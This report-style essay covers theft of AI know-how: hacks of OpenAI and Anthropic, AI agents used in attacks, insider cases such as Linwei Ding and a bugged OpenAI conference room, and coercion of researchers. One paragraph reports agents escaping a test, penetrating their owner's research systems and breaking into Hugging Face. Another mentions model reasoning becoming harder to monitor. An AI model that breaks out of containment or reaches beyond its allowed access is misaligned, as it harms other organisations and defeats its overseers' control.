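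Executives might make this choice because the slowdown from strict security is certain and easy to see, while the benefit is uncertain and hard to see. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its rivals, and strict security would slow its research by a quarter. If the rivals kept up their pace, the company would lose its whole lead in a year, even without a theft. A theft might erase the same three-month lead, but it might never happen. If it did, the company might not notice, or might assume that the rival had discovered the method by itself.

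Competition also gives a company a reason to guard its secrets. Ladish accepted this and thought commercial incentives might bring companies to level 3, and perhaps some to level 4. He doubted they could produce level 5, which he guessed would take about a third of a company's budget. A company that spent that much would fall behind competitors that didn't. Companies are also likely to spend too little because, if a hostile state steals a method and uses it to build weapons, most of the harm falls on people who don't own shares in the company.

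The culture of AI research adds to the problem. Many researchers come from universities, where they discussed their methods freely, and Reuters found that OpenAI and Anthropic had tried to keep a fairly open internal culture to attract staff and encourage new ideas. Openness also lets researchers learn from colleagues' failed experiments instead of repeating them.

Openness can also make AI safer. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the company's oversight bodies that people who see the risks first must be able to disagree openly and work closely with outside experts. A company could in principle allow frank debate about risks while restricting access to its training recipes, but in practice studying the risks can depend on knowing those recipes. Korbak had been investigating why the written reasoning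 of OpenAI's latest models had become harder to monitor, which would be difficult to study without knowing how the company trained them.

Rapid growth probably weakened security further, though its effect is hard to separate from that of competition. Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the security company Abundant Security, told the New York Times that OpenAI's security was about what one would expect from a research lab that had grown very quickly for four years. Habits that suit a small group, such as letting everyone read everything, become more dangerous as the group grows, because each new employee with broad access gives attackers another person to deceive and another account to steal.

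The companies also depend on software they don't control. Mohan Pedhapati, one of the Hacktron researchers, asked why OpenAI was using Slack for projects he compared to building the atomic bomb. A developer who left Anthropic in September 2026 made a similar complaint about the company, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Пробили защиту за 12 часов*. Ladish gave an older example from defence. Chinese hackers stole designs for the American F-35 fighter by starting with the less secure of its many contractors, although the US government had strong reasons to protect the aircraft.

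Replacing outside software with in-house tools would not necessarily improve security. A widely used product has a specialist team and many customers who report flaws, whereas the internal tools at OpenAI that worried Reuters's sources had lacked even regular reviews. The stronger objection to Slack is that it puts so much information in one place. A company can keep using Slack for lunch plans and customer meetings while moving discussions of training methods to a system that fewer people and programs can access.

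### What AI agents change

AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks with little human help, have made it easier to find and exploit security flaws. Saxe estimated that until 2025 only a few thousand people were expert at finding such flaws, and said that agents now let less skilled people do the same. According to the security firm ThreatDown, criminals can pay as little as $800 for illicit access to the kind of account that Hacktron used.

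During the Hacktron operation, the researchers were using Claude Opus 4.8, which failed at a crucial step. Anthropic happened to release Opus 5 that evening, and by the next day the new model had succeeded. This is only one case, and the older model might have succeeded with more time. Still, it suggests that a system that resists attack one day can be vulnerable the next, even if its owner changes nothing.

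States use agents too. In November 2025, Anthropic said that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, often several a second. SFist's *Anthropic Says Its AI Chatbot Was Used By Chinese Hackers* (2025) reports that only a small number of the attacks succeeded. The agents therefore gave the hackers speed and scale more than reliability. The models they used are now about a year out of date.

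The Cathedral case is weaker evidence for the power of agents than it first appears. The company's human researchers had spent several days on Anthropic's own software, while the agents got in through outside tools, which may have been easier to attack. Security specialists quoted in TRT Haber's *Anthropic 12 saatten kısa bir sürede yapay zeka girişimi tarafından hacklendi* saw a basic lapse in managing suppliers rather than a sophisticated AI attack. But agents make such lapses more dangerous, because an attacker can now use them to check every supplier.

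AI agents also help thieves make sense of what they find. The size and complexity of OpenAI's monorepo may once have deterred intruders, who would have needed weeks to find the valuable parts. An agent can read through it far more quickly, so size now protects a large engineering system less than it did.

The companies' own agents create another risk. A coding agent works better when it can see the whole codebase, which is one reason for keeping code in a single repository. Plumb explains that such agents may have broad and lasting access, so an attacker who takes over one employee's account may gain access to everything the agent can reach. She argues that security teams need to distinguish what an agent can read from what it can change. For know-how, reading is the greater danger, because a company can reverse an unauthorised change to its code but not the theft of a method.

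An internal AI assistant can also help a disloyal employee find documents. According to a court filing that Reuters describes, the OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device used an AI tool meant for staff to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. Nothing in the filing, as reported, indicates that the tool showed him anything he lacked permission to see. But permissions at many companies are looser than anyone intends, and even an assistant that respects them lets an employee find documents by asking, when in the past he had to know where to look.

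An AI agent may attack its owner's systems without being told to. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test, penetrated the company's research infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They combined several weaknesses, including previously unknown flaws and leaked passwords, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). The agents weren't working for a rival, but a human intruder could have used the same weaknesses.

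Defenders have the same tools as attackers and some advantages in using them. OpenAI now has AI systems examine almost all security alerts before human analysts see them, and other models search its networks for routes an attacker might take. OpenAI can give these models its full source code and a map of its systems, which an outsider has to work out. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said an agent found 13 security problems on his personal website in about 15 minutes and fixed them in another hour. A personal website is much easier to repair than a large company's systems, where a fix may interrupt someone's work or depend on a supplier, so defenders there can find flaws faster than they can fix them. The balance between attack and defence will depend partly on how long repairs take.

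### The case for the companies

No one has publicly reported that the intruders reached model weights in the 2023 intrusion or the two tests of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have separated their most valuable files from the systems that most employees use, as security specialists had urged. OpenAI says it does the same for its most sensitive research. This claim matters more for protecting know-how, but it is harder to verify, because someone has to decide which of thousands of documents and conversations are sensitive, while a file of weights is easy to identify.

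The companies have also caught some intruders themselves. Anthropic's monitoring picked up part of Cathedral's activity, and OpenAI found the recording device in its conference room. The Hacktron case is less clear. OpenAI acted quickly once it knew about the flaws, but it publicly thanked the researchers for reporting them and didn't claim in its statements that its staff had noticed the intrusion first.

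Both 2026 tests happened because companies encourage outsiders to look for flaws. OpenAI had run such a programme for years, and by March 2025 it had also funded 28 outside research projects on security, according to its *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025). A company that invites attacks will have more known breaches than one that doesn't, so counting incidents can make the more open company look worse. News reports also probably leave out most of the intrusions that a company blocks.

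The public record is also biased in the other direction, because spies, unlike bug hunters, don't announce their successes. Ladish compared leaked lists of the US National Security Agency's targets with publicly known intrusions and said that most of the targets never appeared among them. The public record therefore probably contains too many harmless break-ins by researchers and too few thefts by states. It can show that certain vulnerabilities existed, but not how many people exploited them.

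Protection that once seemed adequate has also become harder to justify as models have become more capable. In 2024 Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said that theft of the company's latest technology would probably not do great harm to society, though it might speed up a malicious developer's later work. A company that believed this had little reason to protect its research like a weapons programme.

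OpenAI responded to the events of July 2026 by taking a quarter of its production engineers off their projects in August and assigning them to security. Brockman said that they had found "a number of serious issues" and fixed them. This is evidence of real effort, but Brockman's statement also confirms that OpenAI still had serious weaknesses that summer, more than three years after a hacker read about GPT-4 in its staff's messages.

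## Insiders who take or reveal secrets without being forced

An insider already has an account and a badge, and often knows which documents a rival would want, while a hacker has to get into the company and then work out which files matter. Fixing software flaws does little to stop insiders.

Insiders have very different intentions. Some copy files to start a business or to help a country they feel loyal to. Some work for a foreign government, which may have recruited them in their job or placed them there from the start. Others take files with them to a competitor. And elicitation can lead even a loyal employee to explain a method to a friendly stranger. (People who give up secrets under threat need a different kind of protection.)

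Even a long investigation may not establish whether an insider was working for a foreign state. Prosecutors pointed to contacts with a foreign state in the cases of Linwei Ding at Google and Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI, but so far they have not proved that either man worked for one.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and wrote software that helps graphics chips run machine learning efficiently. His job gave him access to confidential information about the data centres where Google trains its large models. The US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), alleges that he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023.

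Ding copied material from Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files, and uploaded them. Google let only some employees, including Ding, see its most sensitive files, and it used software to monitor and log certain transfers. Prosecutors said this method helped him avoid immediate detection.

The files described Google's own AI chips, the software that lets chips communicate, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. They covered how to build and run the machines that train models, not the training methods themselves, but they could still help a rival get more training out of the chips it has.

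Accounts differ on how much Linwei Ding took, probably because they count different things. Prosecutors raised the number of files to more than 1,000 in a second indictment in 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding*, and the trial evidence covered more than 2,000 pages. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026), citing Reuters, puts the total at about 14,000 pages, of which 105 contained trade secrets.

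The indictment includes a detailed chronology. The jury later convicted Ding of the thefts, but it did not have to rule on every entry.

| Date | What Ding did | What Google knew |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to May 2023 | Uploaded more than 500 files to a personal account | Nothing until 29 December 2023 |
| June 2022 | Received emails offering him the post of chief technology officer at Rongshu, a Chinese start-up | Nothing |
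| By 30 May 2023 | Founded his own company in China, Zhisuan | Nothing |
| 24 November 2023 | Presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing | Nothing until 29 December |
| 2 December 2023 | Uploaded more files to a second account | Detected these uploads and questioned him |
| 8 December 2023 | Signed a statement that he had destroyed all his copies | Didn't know about the earlier files |
| 26 December 2023 | Resigned, having booked a one-way flight to Beijing | Didn't know about the flight |
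| 29 December 2023 | Was still employed | Learned of his presentation, locked his laptop and found the earlier uploads |

More than nineteen months passed between the first upload and the discovery. Google had kept records that let its investigators reconstruct the uploads, but they searched those records only after a tip about Ding's activities in Beijing, according to The Wire China.

Google missed its best chance to stop Ding in early December, when it caught him moving confidential files to a private account. Ding said he wanted evidence of his own work and had no plans to leave. Google had him sign the statement, and apparently did not look far enough back through his activity to find the first 500 files. According to the trial evidence, he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, so he did it after signing, and Google might have prevented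 it by searching the logs on 8 December.

He also misled Google about where he was. Surveillance footage showed another employee scanning Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* identifies that employee as an intern.

### Why the espionage convictions failed

In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. To prove theft of trade secrets, prosecutors had to show that he meant to benefit someone other than Google. For economic espionage, they had to show that he knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. The maximum sentence is 10 years for each count of theft and 15 for each count of espionage.

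*Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the US Department of Justice's announcement of the verdict, quotes an FBI official as saying that Ding stole the secrets on behalf of China's government. Prosecutors had shown that Ding applied for a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai and wrote that he would help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. They also presented evidence that he intended to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government.

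Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions in August. He ruled that no rational jury could have found beyond reasonable doubt that, between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Ding applied to the talent plan in late 2023, months after those uploads, so his application is weak evidence of what he intended when he made them.

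The seven convictions for stealing trade secrets stand, although Ding is appealing. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release, with a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. The range under the sentencing guidelines was zero to six months, and his lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. Chhabria thought this too light for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property".

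On the evidence that has survived so far, Ding belongs with the insiders who steal for gain. He began uploading files before the earliest emails prosecutors described about the Rongshu job, so that offer probably didn't prompt him to start. In a document he circulated in late 2023, Zhisuan claimed experience with Google's platform and proposed to "replicate and upgrade it". His lawyers say the company is now defunct.

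### The recorder at OpenAI

Alfozan's case is at a much earlier stage. No jury has heard it, and most of the public information comes from prosecutors who wanted to keep him in jail and lawyers who wanted him released.

Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. It was built on a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone and a memory card, according to The National's *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (2026).

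OpenAI said it had used its own AI product to trace the device to an employee. On 9 October, the FBI arrested Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had joined the company in July 2025. Prosecutors said security cameras had repeatedly shown him near the room, where he was not authorized to attend meetings. Hindustan Times' *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device* adds that he allegedly asked an internal tool which rooms executives and outside partners used.

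Prosecutors also allege that in late September he used his wife's chatbot account to ask how to build a continuous recorder, how to start recording when someone spoke, and how to encrypt the memory card. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that he allegedly modified the device so that no data passed between it and the television. These alleged steps suggest that he tried to avoid detection, but they don't show who would receive the recordings.

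The most serious allegations came in a filing of 23 November. Investigators had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, including dozens of recordings of conversations at OpenAI in September. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* reports that many concerned "what may be trade secrets", in the prosecutors' words. He had allegedly sorted the files by date, renamed them by content, and used AI to transcribe some. He also appeared to have uploaded some to Dropbox. His phone held a photograph of a confidential document about OpenAI's partnership with another company.

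The recordings ran to more than 160 hours and included at least one meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government, according to Antena 3, citing the Financial Times. Prosecutors say he installed the device behind the television on 28 September, so it could have recorded for at most three days before OpenAI found it. If their figures are right, most of the audio came from another device or an earlier installation. Investigators reported finding a similar recorder in his bag and, on his phone, a photograph of at least one other concealed recorder.

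A person speaking without interruption for 160 hours, at 5,000 words per half hour, would say about 1.6 million words. That is roughly 10 megabytes of plain text, which a limit on outgoing data would hardly delay.

It is unclear how much of the recorded material concerned training methods. Prosecutors said the recordings covered OpenAI's partnerships and capabilities, and that meetings in the room often included proprietary research. In October, OpenAI said it had no indication that the employee had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026). That statement didn't cover what people had said in meetings, and OpenAI made it weeks before prosecutors described the audio files.

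### The Saudi contacts and the defence

Prosecutors say that throughout 2025 and 2026 Alfozan exchanged frequent messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who urged him to return and join a Saudi AI initiative. He agreed, but said he would wait until his OpenAI shares vested. In August and September he was also allegedly in contact with officials of the Saudi communications ministry, including the minister, and he searched OpenAI's internal information for details of the company's meetings with them. The FBI arrested him three days before he was due to take a one-way flight to Riyadh with his wife and baby. They left without him the day after his arrest, allegedly on tickets that a Saudi military official had bought.

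These contacts would interest any investigator, but many could have an innocent explanation. Alfozan was reportedly OpenAI's only Saudi employee and a partner in Raed Ventures, a Riyadh investment fund, so he had ordinary reasons to know Saudi officials. He was also about to start two months of parental leave.

Cybernews' *OpenAI bugging suspect reportedly in contact with Saudi royal*, relaying CNBC, reports that the October filing did not say whether the royal had told the suspect to install a recorder or steal information. Prosecutors have not alleged in the later filings, as reported, that he gave a recording to anyone in the Saudi government.

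The indictment of 27 October charges Alfozan with intercepting oral communications. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* points out that the charges do not include theft of trade secrets or economic espionage. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty and faces up to five years in prison if convicted. The trial is due to begin in January 2027.

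Alfozan's lawyers deny that he was stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia. They describe him as merely an overly curious tinkerer, and say he has cooperated with investigators and let them search his phone. In a motion for his release, they wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work for a foreign government, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Prosecutors replied that the motion wrongly presumed their investigation was over.

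Curiosity might explain why an engineer would build a recorder, but it explains less well why he would record dozens of meetings, label them by subject and photograph a confidential document, if he did those things. He could have done them without working for a foreign state, because someone with investments and a possible new job in the same industry could profit from inside information himself. Prosecutors say that in October he wrote to a member of the royal family about joining Echelon, a Saudi prince's AI start-up.

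The courts have been cautious too. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse first refused bail, partly because the Saudi consulate had offered to pay it. On 24 November he allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) reports that Alfozan was to pay half and three friends were to guarantee the rest. Chhabria, who had also tried Ding, had earlier questioned whether Alfozan should stay in custody without evidence that might support a more serious charge. On 25 November prosecutors asked the court to revoke the release, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* gives the hearing date as 3 December.

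Prosecutors have proved that Saudi Arabia recruited an insider at another American technology company. In 2022 a jury found Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, guilty of spying for the kingdom. Prosecutors said he had passed on private information about users linked to its critics in exchange for hundreds of thousands of dollars, and they had evidence of what he provided and what he received. No comparable evidence about Alfozan has yet become public.

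Both AI cases also show the limits of checking people only when they are hired. Aviv Nahum told the Wall Street Journal that companies traditionally verify someone's identity and then trust what they do, so they can miss a threat that develops later. Nahum has a commercial interest, since his company, Above Security, sells tools for detecting insiders, but Ding's record supports his claim. Ding had worked at Google for three years before his first known upload.

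### Files that go to a competitor

An employee who moves to a competitor can simply copy some files in his last week and use them in his new job. Changing jobs and using general skills are both lawful, which makes it hard to prove what else he took.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, claiming that OpenAI had obtained its secrets by hiring its staff. A federal judge dismissed the case in June 2026 and did not let xAI amend its complaint again. According to Law360, xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from the former employees. The dismissal doesn't show that the employees took nothing, since an employer can hire someone who has secret files without asking for them or knowing about them. xAI has brought a separate case against an engineer who joined OpenAI. Apple and OpenAI are also in court over claims that departing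 staff took confidential files.

An owner who sues must show that it took reasonable measures to keep the information secret. Ding's lawyers argued that many of Google's employees and contractors could see much of what he copied. The jury rejected the argument, but a company that lets most of its engineers read its training code might have more trouble answering it.

The standard for reasonable protection is likely to rise. Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* (2026) quotes James Pooley, a trade-secrets lawyer, who expects companies will have to do more to meet it, as happened when hacking became more common. An owner can also lose legal protection through carelessness. In January 2026 a California judge rejected a claim against OpenAI because the plaintiff had typed her secret into ChatGPT, which disclosed it to others who had no duty to protect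 it.

Trade-secret law can deter theft, though Ding's punishment shows that the deterrent may be modest. Rongshu had offered him a salary of about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares. His fine and restitution total about $214,000, or a little over 14 months of that salary. The prison term and the loss of his career are heavier penalties, and he may also have to leave the United States. But an American sentence may do little to deter someone who expects to be living abroad before anyone notices the theft.

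The law can also compensate an owner who discovers the theft and can prove the loss. Proof is difficult because a training method often leaves no visible trace in the finished model. The thief or his employer may also be unable to pay for the loss of a lead worth billions.

A court can order a company to delete files and stop using a method, but engineers who have read the files still know which approach worked and which failed. They can avoid the failures without copying any code, and nobody could easily tell this from good judgement. An order also has little force against a company in a country that won't enforce it. In October 2026 the US government turned to sanctions instead, Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* describes the targets as Ding's business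 network. Sanctions can make it harder for these companies to do business, but they don't return the know-how either.

### What companies teach staff about strangers

Elicitation works because researchers like to talk about their work and correct mistakes. Suppose a stranger at a conference remarks that a certain number format must make long training runs unstable. If a researcher replies that it was fine once her team changed one setting, she has revealed that her company uses the format and that a fix exists. If the stranger also learns which setting, he has the fix. The researcher may not remember the exchange the next day.

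OpenAI uses a story set at a playground to warn its employees about revealing secrets in casual conversation. A spy who has brought a child befriends an employee who is there with their own child, and asks about the employee's work during small talk. The Wall Street Journal, in an article that Mint reprinted, describes this as a training scenario, so it isn't evidence that a spy has done it. Anthropic and Google have warned their staff about similar approaches.

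OpenAI also warns of "honey pots", agents who use sex or romance to get close to a target. Its trainers tell a story in which spies sent a blonde woman with champagne to a US diplomat's hotel room in Russia. When he turned her away, they sent a red-haired woman, and then a young man. An agent who becomes the target's partner can elicit secrets slowly by hearing about the target's day every evening, and seduction can also give a spy material for blackmail.

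OpenAI tells employees not to wear its logo outside the office, to use screen filters on public transport, and to wipe whiteboards in case someone has compromised the cleaning or kitchen staff. These measures take little effort and probably stop some casual observation. Hiding the logo does less to conceal employees who name their employer on LinkedIn, as Alfozan did.

Security training is best suited to loyal employees who don't realise they are targets. It gives them a reason to end a conversation and perhaps to report it, which could alert the security team to someone approaching several colleagues. It does almost nothing to prevent deliberate theft. Google had trained Ding's colleagues to protect its secrets and made every employee sign an agreement to do so.

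The training's effectiveness against elicitation is harder to judge. A company could test it by hiring people to strike up conversations with its researchers and counting how often they learn something secret, much as security teams send fake phishing emails. Without such a test, the company knows how many employees attended the course but can't tell whether they would recognise elicitation in a friendly conversation.

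### Are Chinese spies already inside?

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, has said he is 90 per cent sure that Chinese spies are inside the leading AI companies. His view carries some weight because he knew how one of the companies worked. But a competent spy would hide from colleagues as well as from the security team, so a researcher can't easily tell whether a company has one.

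The 90 per cent figure requires only a low rate of spying. If the leading companies have 10,000 employees between them, and each has the same independent chance of being a Chinese spy, that chance needs to be only about 1 in 4,300 for the probability of at least one spy to reach 90 per cent. A rate that low is plausible even without evidence about any particular person, because China has a strong motive and large intelligence services, and the companies have hired thousands of people quickly.

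For the same reason, a company can learn little about its losses from the claim. It would be true even if the only spy worked in sales and had never seen a training recipe. It would be more useful to estimate how many spies have access to the best methods and how much they have sent home, but the 90 per cent figure is not enough to work out either.

It also doesn't justify suspecting every Chinese colleague. Some officials in the Trump administration treat the employment of Chinese nationals as a security weakness, but China supplies much of the world's top AI talent. If 2,000 of the 10,000 employees were Chinese and all the spies were among them, the same calculation would give two or three spies on average, and more than 1,990 of the Chinese employees would have done nothing wrong.

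The public cases don't settle the matter. Alfozan's alleged contacts were with Saudi Arabia, and the judge overturned the finding that Ding had meant to help the Chinese government. Randy Watt, whose firm assesses security threats for companies, told the Wall Street Journal that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there", but this is a rule of thumb from someone who sells such assessments. But the lack of a surviving conviction is weak evidence that there are no spies, because intelligence services try hard to avoid trials, and their victims often do too.

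Better evidence would connect a particular employee to a Chinese agency through instructions, payments or deliveries, as prosecutors did with Abouammo and Saudi Arabia. A defector's files might contain such evidence. A company could also put a unique false detail in each copy of a restricted document and watch for those details in Chinese research. A match would show whose copy had leaked, but not whether that person had sent it or a hacker had taken it from their laptop. A Chinese model that used a similar method would be much weaker evidence, since its developers might have found the method themselves.

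## Forcing researchers to talk

Coercion means making someone give up a secret by threatening to harm them or people they care about. A coerced researcher may be loyal to her company and know exactly what the secret is worth, but reveal it because she believes the threat. By contrast, an employee who takes a bribe wants the money, and one who falls for seduction or elicitation may not realise he is giving anything away.

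Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore list extortion as a separate route for stealing know-how. *Evolving Bitcoin Custody* (2023), which covers safe cryptocurrency storage, also distinguishes coercing a person who controls the money from corrupting them. It notes that the law can deter malicious employees. The law deters a victim of coercion much less, because she may have to choose between risking prison and letting her brother be harmed.

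### Why encryption doesn't stop it

Cryptographers use the term "rubber-hose cryptanalysis" for getting a secret key by threatening or torturing its holder instead of breaking the code. People who store cryptocurrency joke grimly about a similar "five-dollar wrench attack", which *Secure User-friendly Blockchain Modular Wallet Design Using Android & OP-TEE* (2025) explains as a robber using a cheap tool to force the owner to unlock even the most advanced digital security.

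Passwords, encryption and access controls don't stop a coerced researcher because she is allowed to read the secret. *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026) makes this point about cryptocurrency, where a transfer made by a coerced owner is technically valid and can't be reversed. There is little for the company's monitoring to detect when a researcher logs in as usual and opens documents she needs for her work, and she doesn't have to log in at all if she remembers the method.

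Some encryption software tries to protect people under threat by hiding that certain files exist. The owner can unlock a harmless set, and nobody can prove that there are others. It is just as hard to prove what a researcher remembers. That may help her keep a secret, but she also can't prove she has told everything, so the threats may continue after she has nothing left to reveal.

### What coercion has looked like elsewhere

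Threats can involve legal or financial harm as well as physical harm, according to RAND. Elsewhere, the same study describes a mild case of official pressure, in which US border officers detained Sidd Bikkannavar, who worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, when he came back from Chile and pressured him into letting them search his NASA phone. The officers may have had no interest in his work, but airport officials could evidently get into a scientist's work device without hurting anyone.

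An adversary can also lead an employee into an offence and then threaten to expose it. Both RAND studies describe someone who persuades an employee to commit a small violation, such as copying one file, and then threatens to report him unless he continues. Each further step gives the employee more to hide. The security consultant Randy Watt told the Wall Street Journal that spies may also look for personal secrets to use for blackmail, according to the article in Mint.

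A government can put pressure on someone who lives abroad through their relatives. RAND cites accusations that Russia forced Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy by threatening to kill their families. If the accusations are true, the threats worked on people whose profession had prepared them for hostile states, and few AI researchers have had such preparation. In 2023 a federal jury in Brooklyn convicted three men of stalking for their part in a Chinese campaign to make a former official living in New Jersey return home. The organisers had flown in his elderly father to warn him that his family would suffer if he refused. They wanted him to return, not to reveal information, but the same kind of threat could be used to obtain a secret.

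The House Homeland Security Committee (2025) cites a broader count by Freedom House, an American group that monitors political rights. Between 2014 and 2022, Freedom House recorded 854 assassinations, kidnappings, assaults, detentions and deportations, about 95 a year, in campaigns by 38 governments against people abroad. It considers China a top perpetrator. Many states are thus willing to use force outside their borders, but the count doesn't show how many victims held technical secrets, and it leaves out threats that never became physical.

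Governments can more easily detain people who are already inside their borders, including visitors. Iran arrested Ahmadreza Djalali, an Iranian-Swedish specialist in disaster medicine, in 2016 while he was visiting at the invitation of Iranian universities. A court later sentenced him to death for spying for Israel. Djalali has said that Iran was punishing him for refusing to spy for it in Europe.

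Exit bans are milder, and China already restricts travel by some of its own AI researchers. Companies have asked leading engineers to hand in their passports because their work might involve state or commercial secrets, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. The first reports concerned DeepSeek, soon after it released its R1 model. These bans are meant to keep know-how in the country, not to extract it, but a government that can stop researchers from leaving can also require them to cooperate before it lets them go.

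The clearest recent examples of violence used to obtain a secret come from cryptocurrency. In France, kidnappers demanded a ransom in digital assets in a case linked to a wealthy entrepreneur's family, and police freed the victim. In the United States, attackers allegedly held an investor captive and hurt him to make him reveal his keys. RAND reports that soldiers also used force against technical staff on the day of Myanmar's 2021 coup, when they broke into data centres across the country and held employees at gunpoint if they resisted.

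### The dispute over China's intelligence law

Many warnings about Chinese researchers cite the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law". On the broadest reading, any Chinese citizen anywhere must spy if Beijing asks. A Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee document similarly claims that Chinese scientists who deal with the US Department of Energy have to respond to their government "regardless of their personal views".

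The Chinese government rejects this reading. In 2019 Li Keqiang, then premier, said China had not asked its companies to spy on other countries and would not do so. Those who read the law more narrowly also cite the phrase "in accordance with the law" and another article that requires intelligence agencies to respect people's lawful rights.

The dispute matters less for coercion than it may seem. A researcher in California is unlikely to give up a secret because of Article 7, but she might if she fears what officials could do to her parents. Where courts don't restrain the security services, officials can threaten her parents with or without the law. The law's existence is not evidence that they have done so.

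In 2025 the Stanford Review, a student newspaper, alleged that handlers were asking Chinese graduate researchers in AI and robotics laboratories for methods and colleagues' names, and that the families of those who refused faced threats at home. TBPN Digest's *Stanford Review reporters reveal year-long investigation into CCP academic espionage on campus* (2025) summarises the findings. The alleged pressure would be close to the coercion of a frontier AI researcher, but the claim comes from a newspaper rather than a court and concerns a university rather than a company.

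### Could it happen at an AI company?

Warnings about this are not new. Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) already counted employees whom authoritarian home countries pressure into spying among the dangers AI companies face. The argument behind such warnings has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some people hold valuable training methods in their heads.
2. Some states can reach those people or their families.
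3. Threats can make loyal people reveal secrets.
4. A company therefore can't rely on loyalty and encryption alone.

This conclusion is modest. It would be true even if coercion were rare and gave rivals little that they could use.

A coerced researcher could recite a short method from memory, or copy a long one if they had access to it. But an engineer who has learned to recognise a failing training run may be unable to explain how she does it, so a state that wanted her skill would have to put her to work. The Soviet Union did this to more than 2,000 German specialists in October 1946, moving them and their families east to work on rockets and other weapons. But it was occupying their part of Germany, and no foreign state has such control over San Francisco.

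Many researchers have ties to a country that might put pressure on them. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* reports that nearly half of the world's top-tier AI researchers come from China, judging by where they took their first degrees. Among top AI specialists working in the United States the share is 38 per cent, slightly more than the share of Americans, according to Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA*. Many of them presumably have relatives in China. These figures show roughly how many people the Chinese government might reach, but not how many it has threatened or how many would give in. They also cover researchers in general, whereas only some of a company's staff know its best methods. Other governments might put pressure on their own diasporas, and any government can detain a visiting researcher.

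The evidence that threats work on loyal people is strong in general, but it doesn't show how a particular person will respond. Djalali says he refused. But a state that can approach several people may need only one to give in.

### Whether a forced answer is any use

Criminals attack holders of cryptocurrency because a key is a nearly ideal secret to extort. A training method is much less convenient.

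| | Cryptocurrency key | Training method |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed to check an answer | Minutes at most | Days to months of experiments |
| Effect of a small error | The key fails | The method may partly work |
| What else the thief needs | An internet connection | Chips, data and engineers |
| Value to an ordinary criminal | Immediate | Depends on finding a buyer |

A rival can test a method by trying it, but may struggle to find the errors in a partly correct answer. Suppose a researcher describes ten settings, each with five plausible values, and gets two wrong, either deliberately or because she has forgotten. If the settings work independently, engineers can change one at a time, which leaves 40 variants to try. If the two wrong settings affect each other, the engineers may have to try up to 720 combinations. Most of these could be small, cheap runs, but some methods fail only at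 full scale, where each attempt is expensive.

These difficulties give less protection than one might infer from the numbers. A capable rival employs people who can recognise an implausible answer, and it may have stolen documents to check the researcher's answers against. Even an incomplete account can save the rival months of work. If the rival can still coerce her, it can demand files instead of recollections. Giving a false answer is also dangerous for the researcher, because the people who threatened her may find out.

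### What holds states back

An employee is more likely to report a threat than a deception. RAND points out that a spy can hide who he works for and invent a goal that suits the employee's beliefs. An employee who believes the story has no reason to report him. One who has been threatened, though, knows she is a target, and if she goes to the FBI, the state may lose its agents and face sanctions or expulsions. More extreme threats, such as kidnapping relatives, are also harder to carry out and riskier for the attacker.

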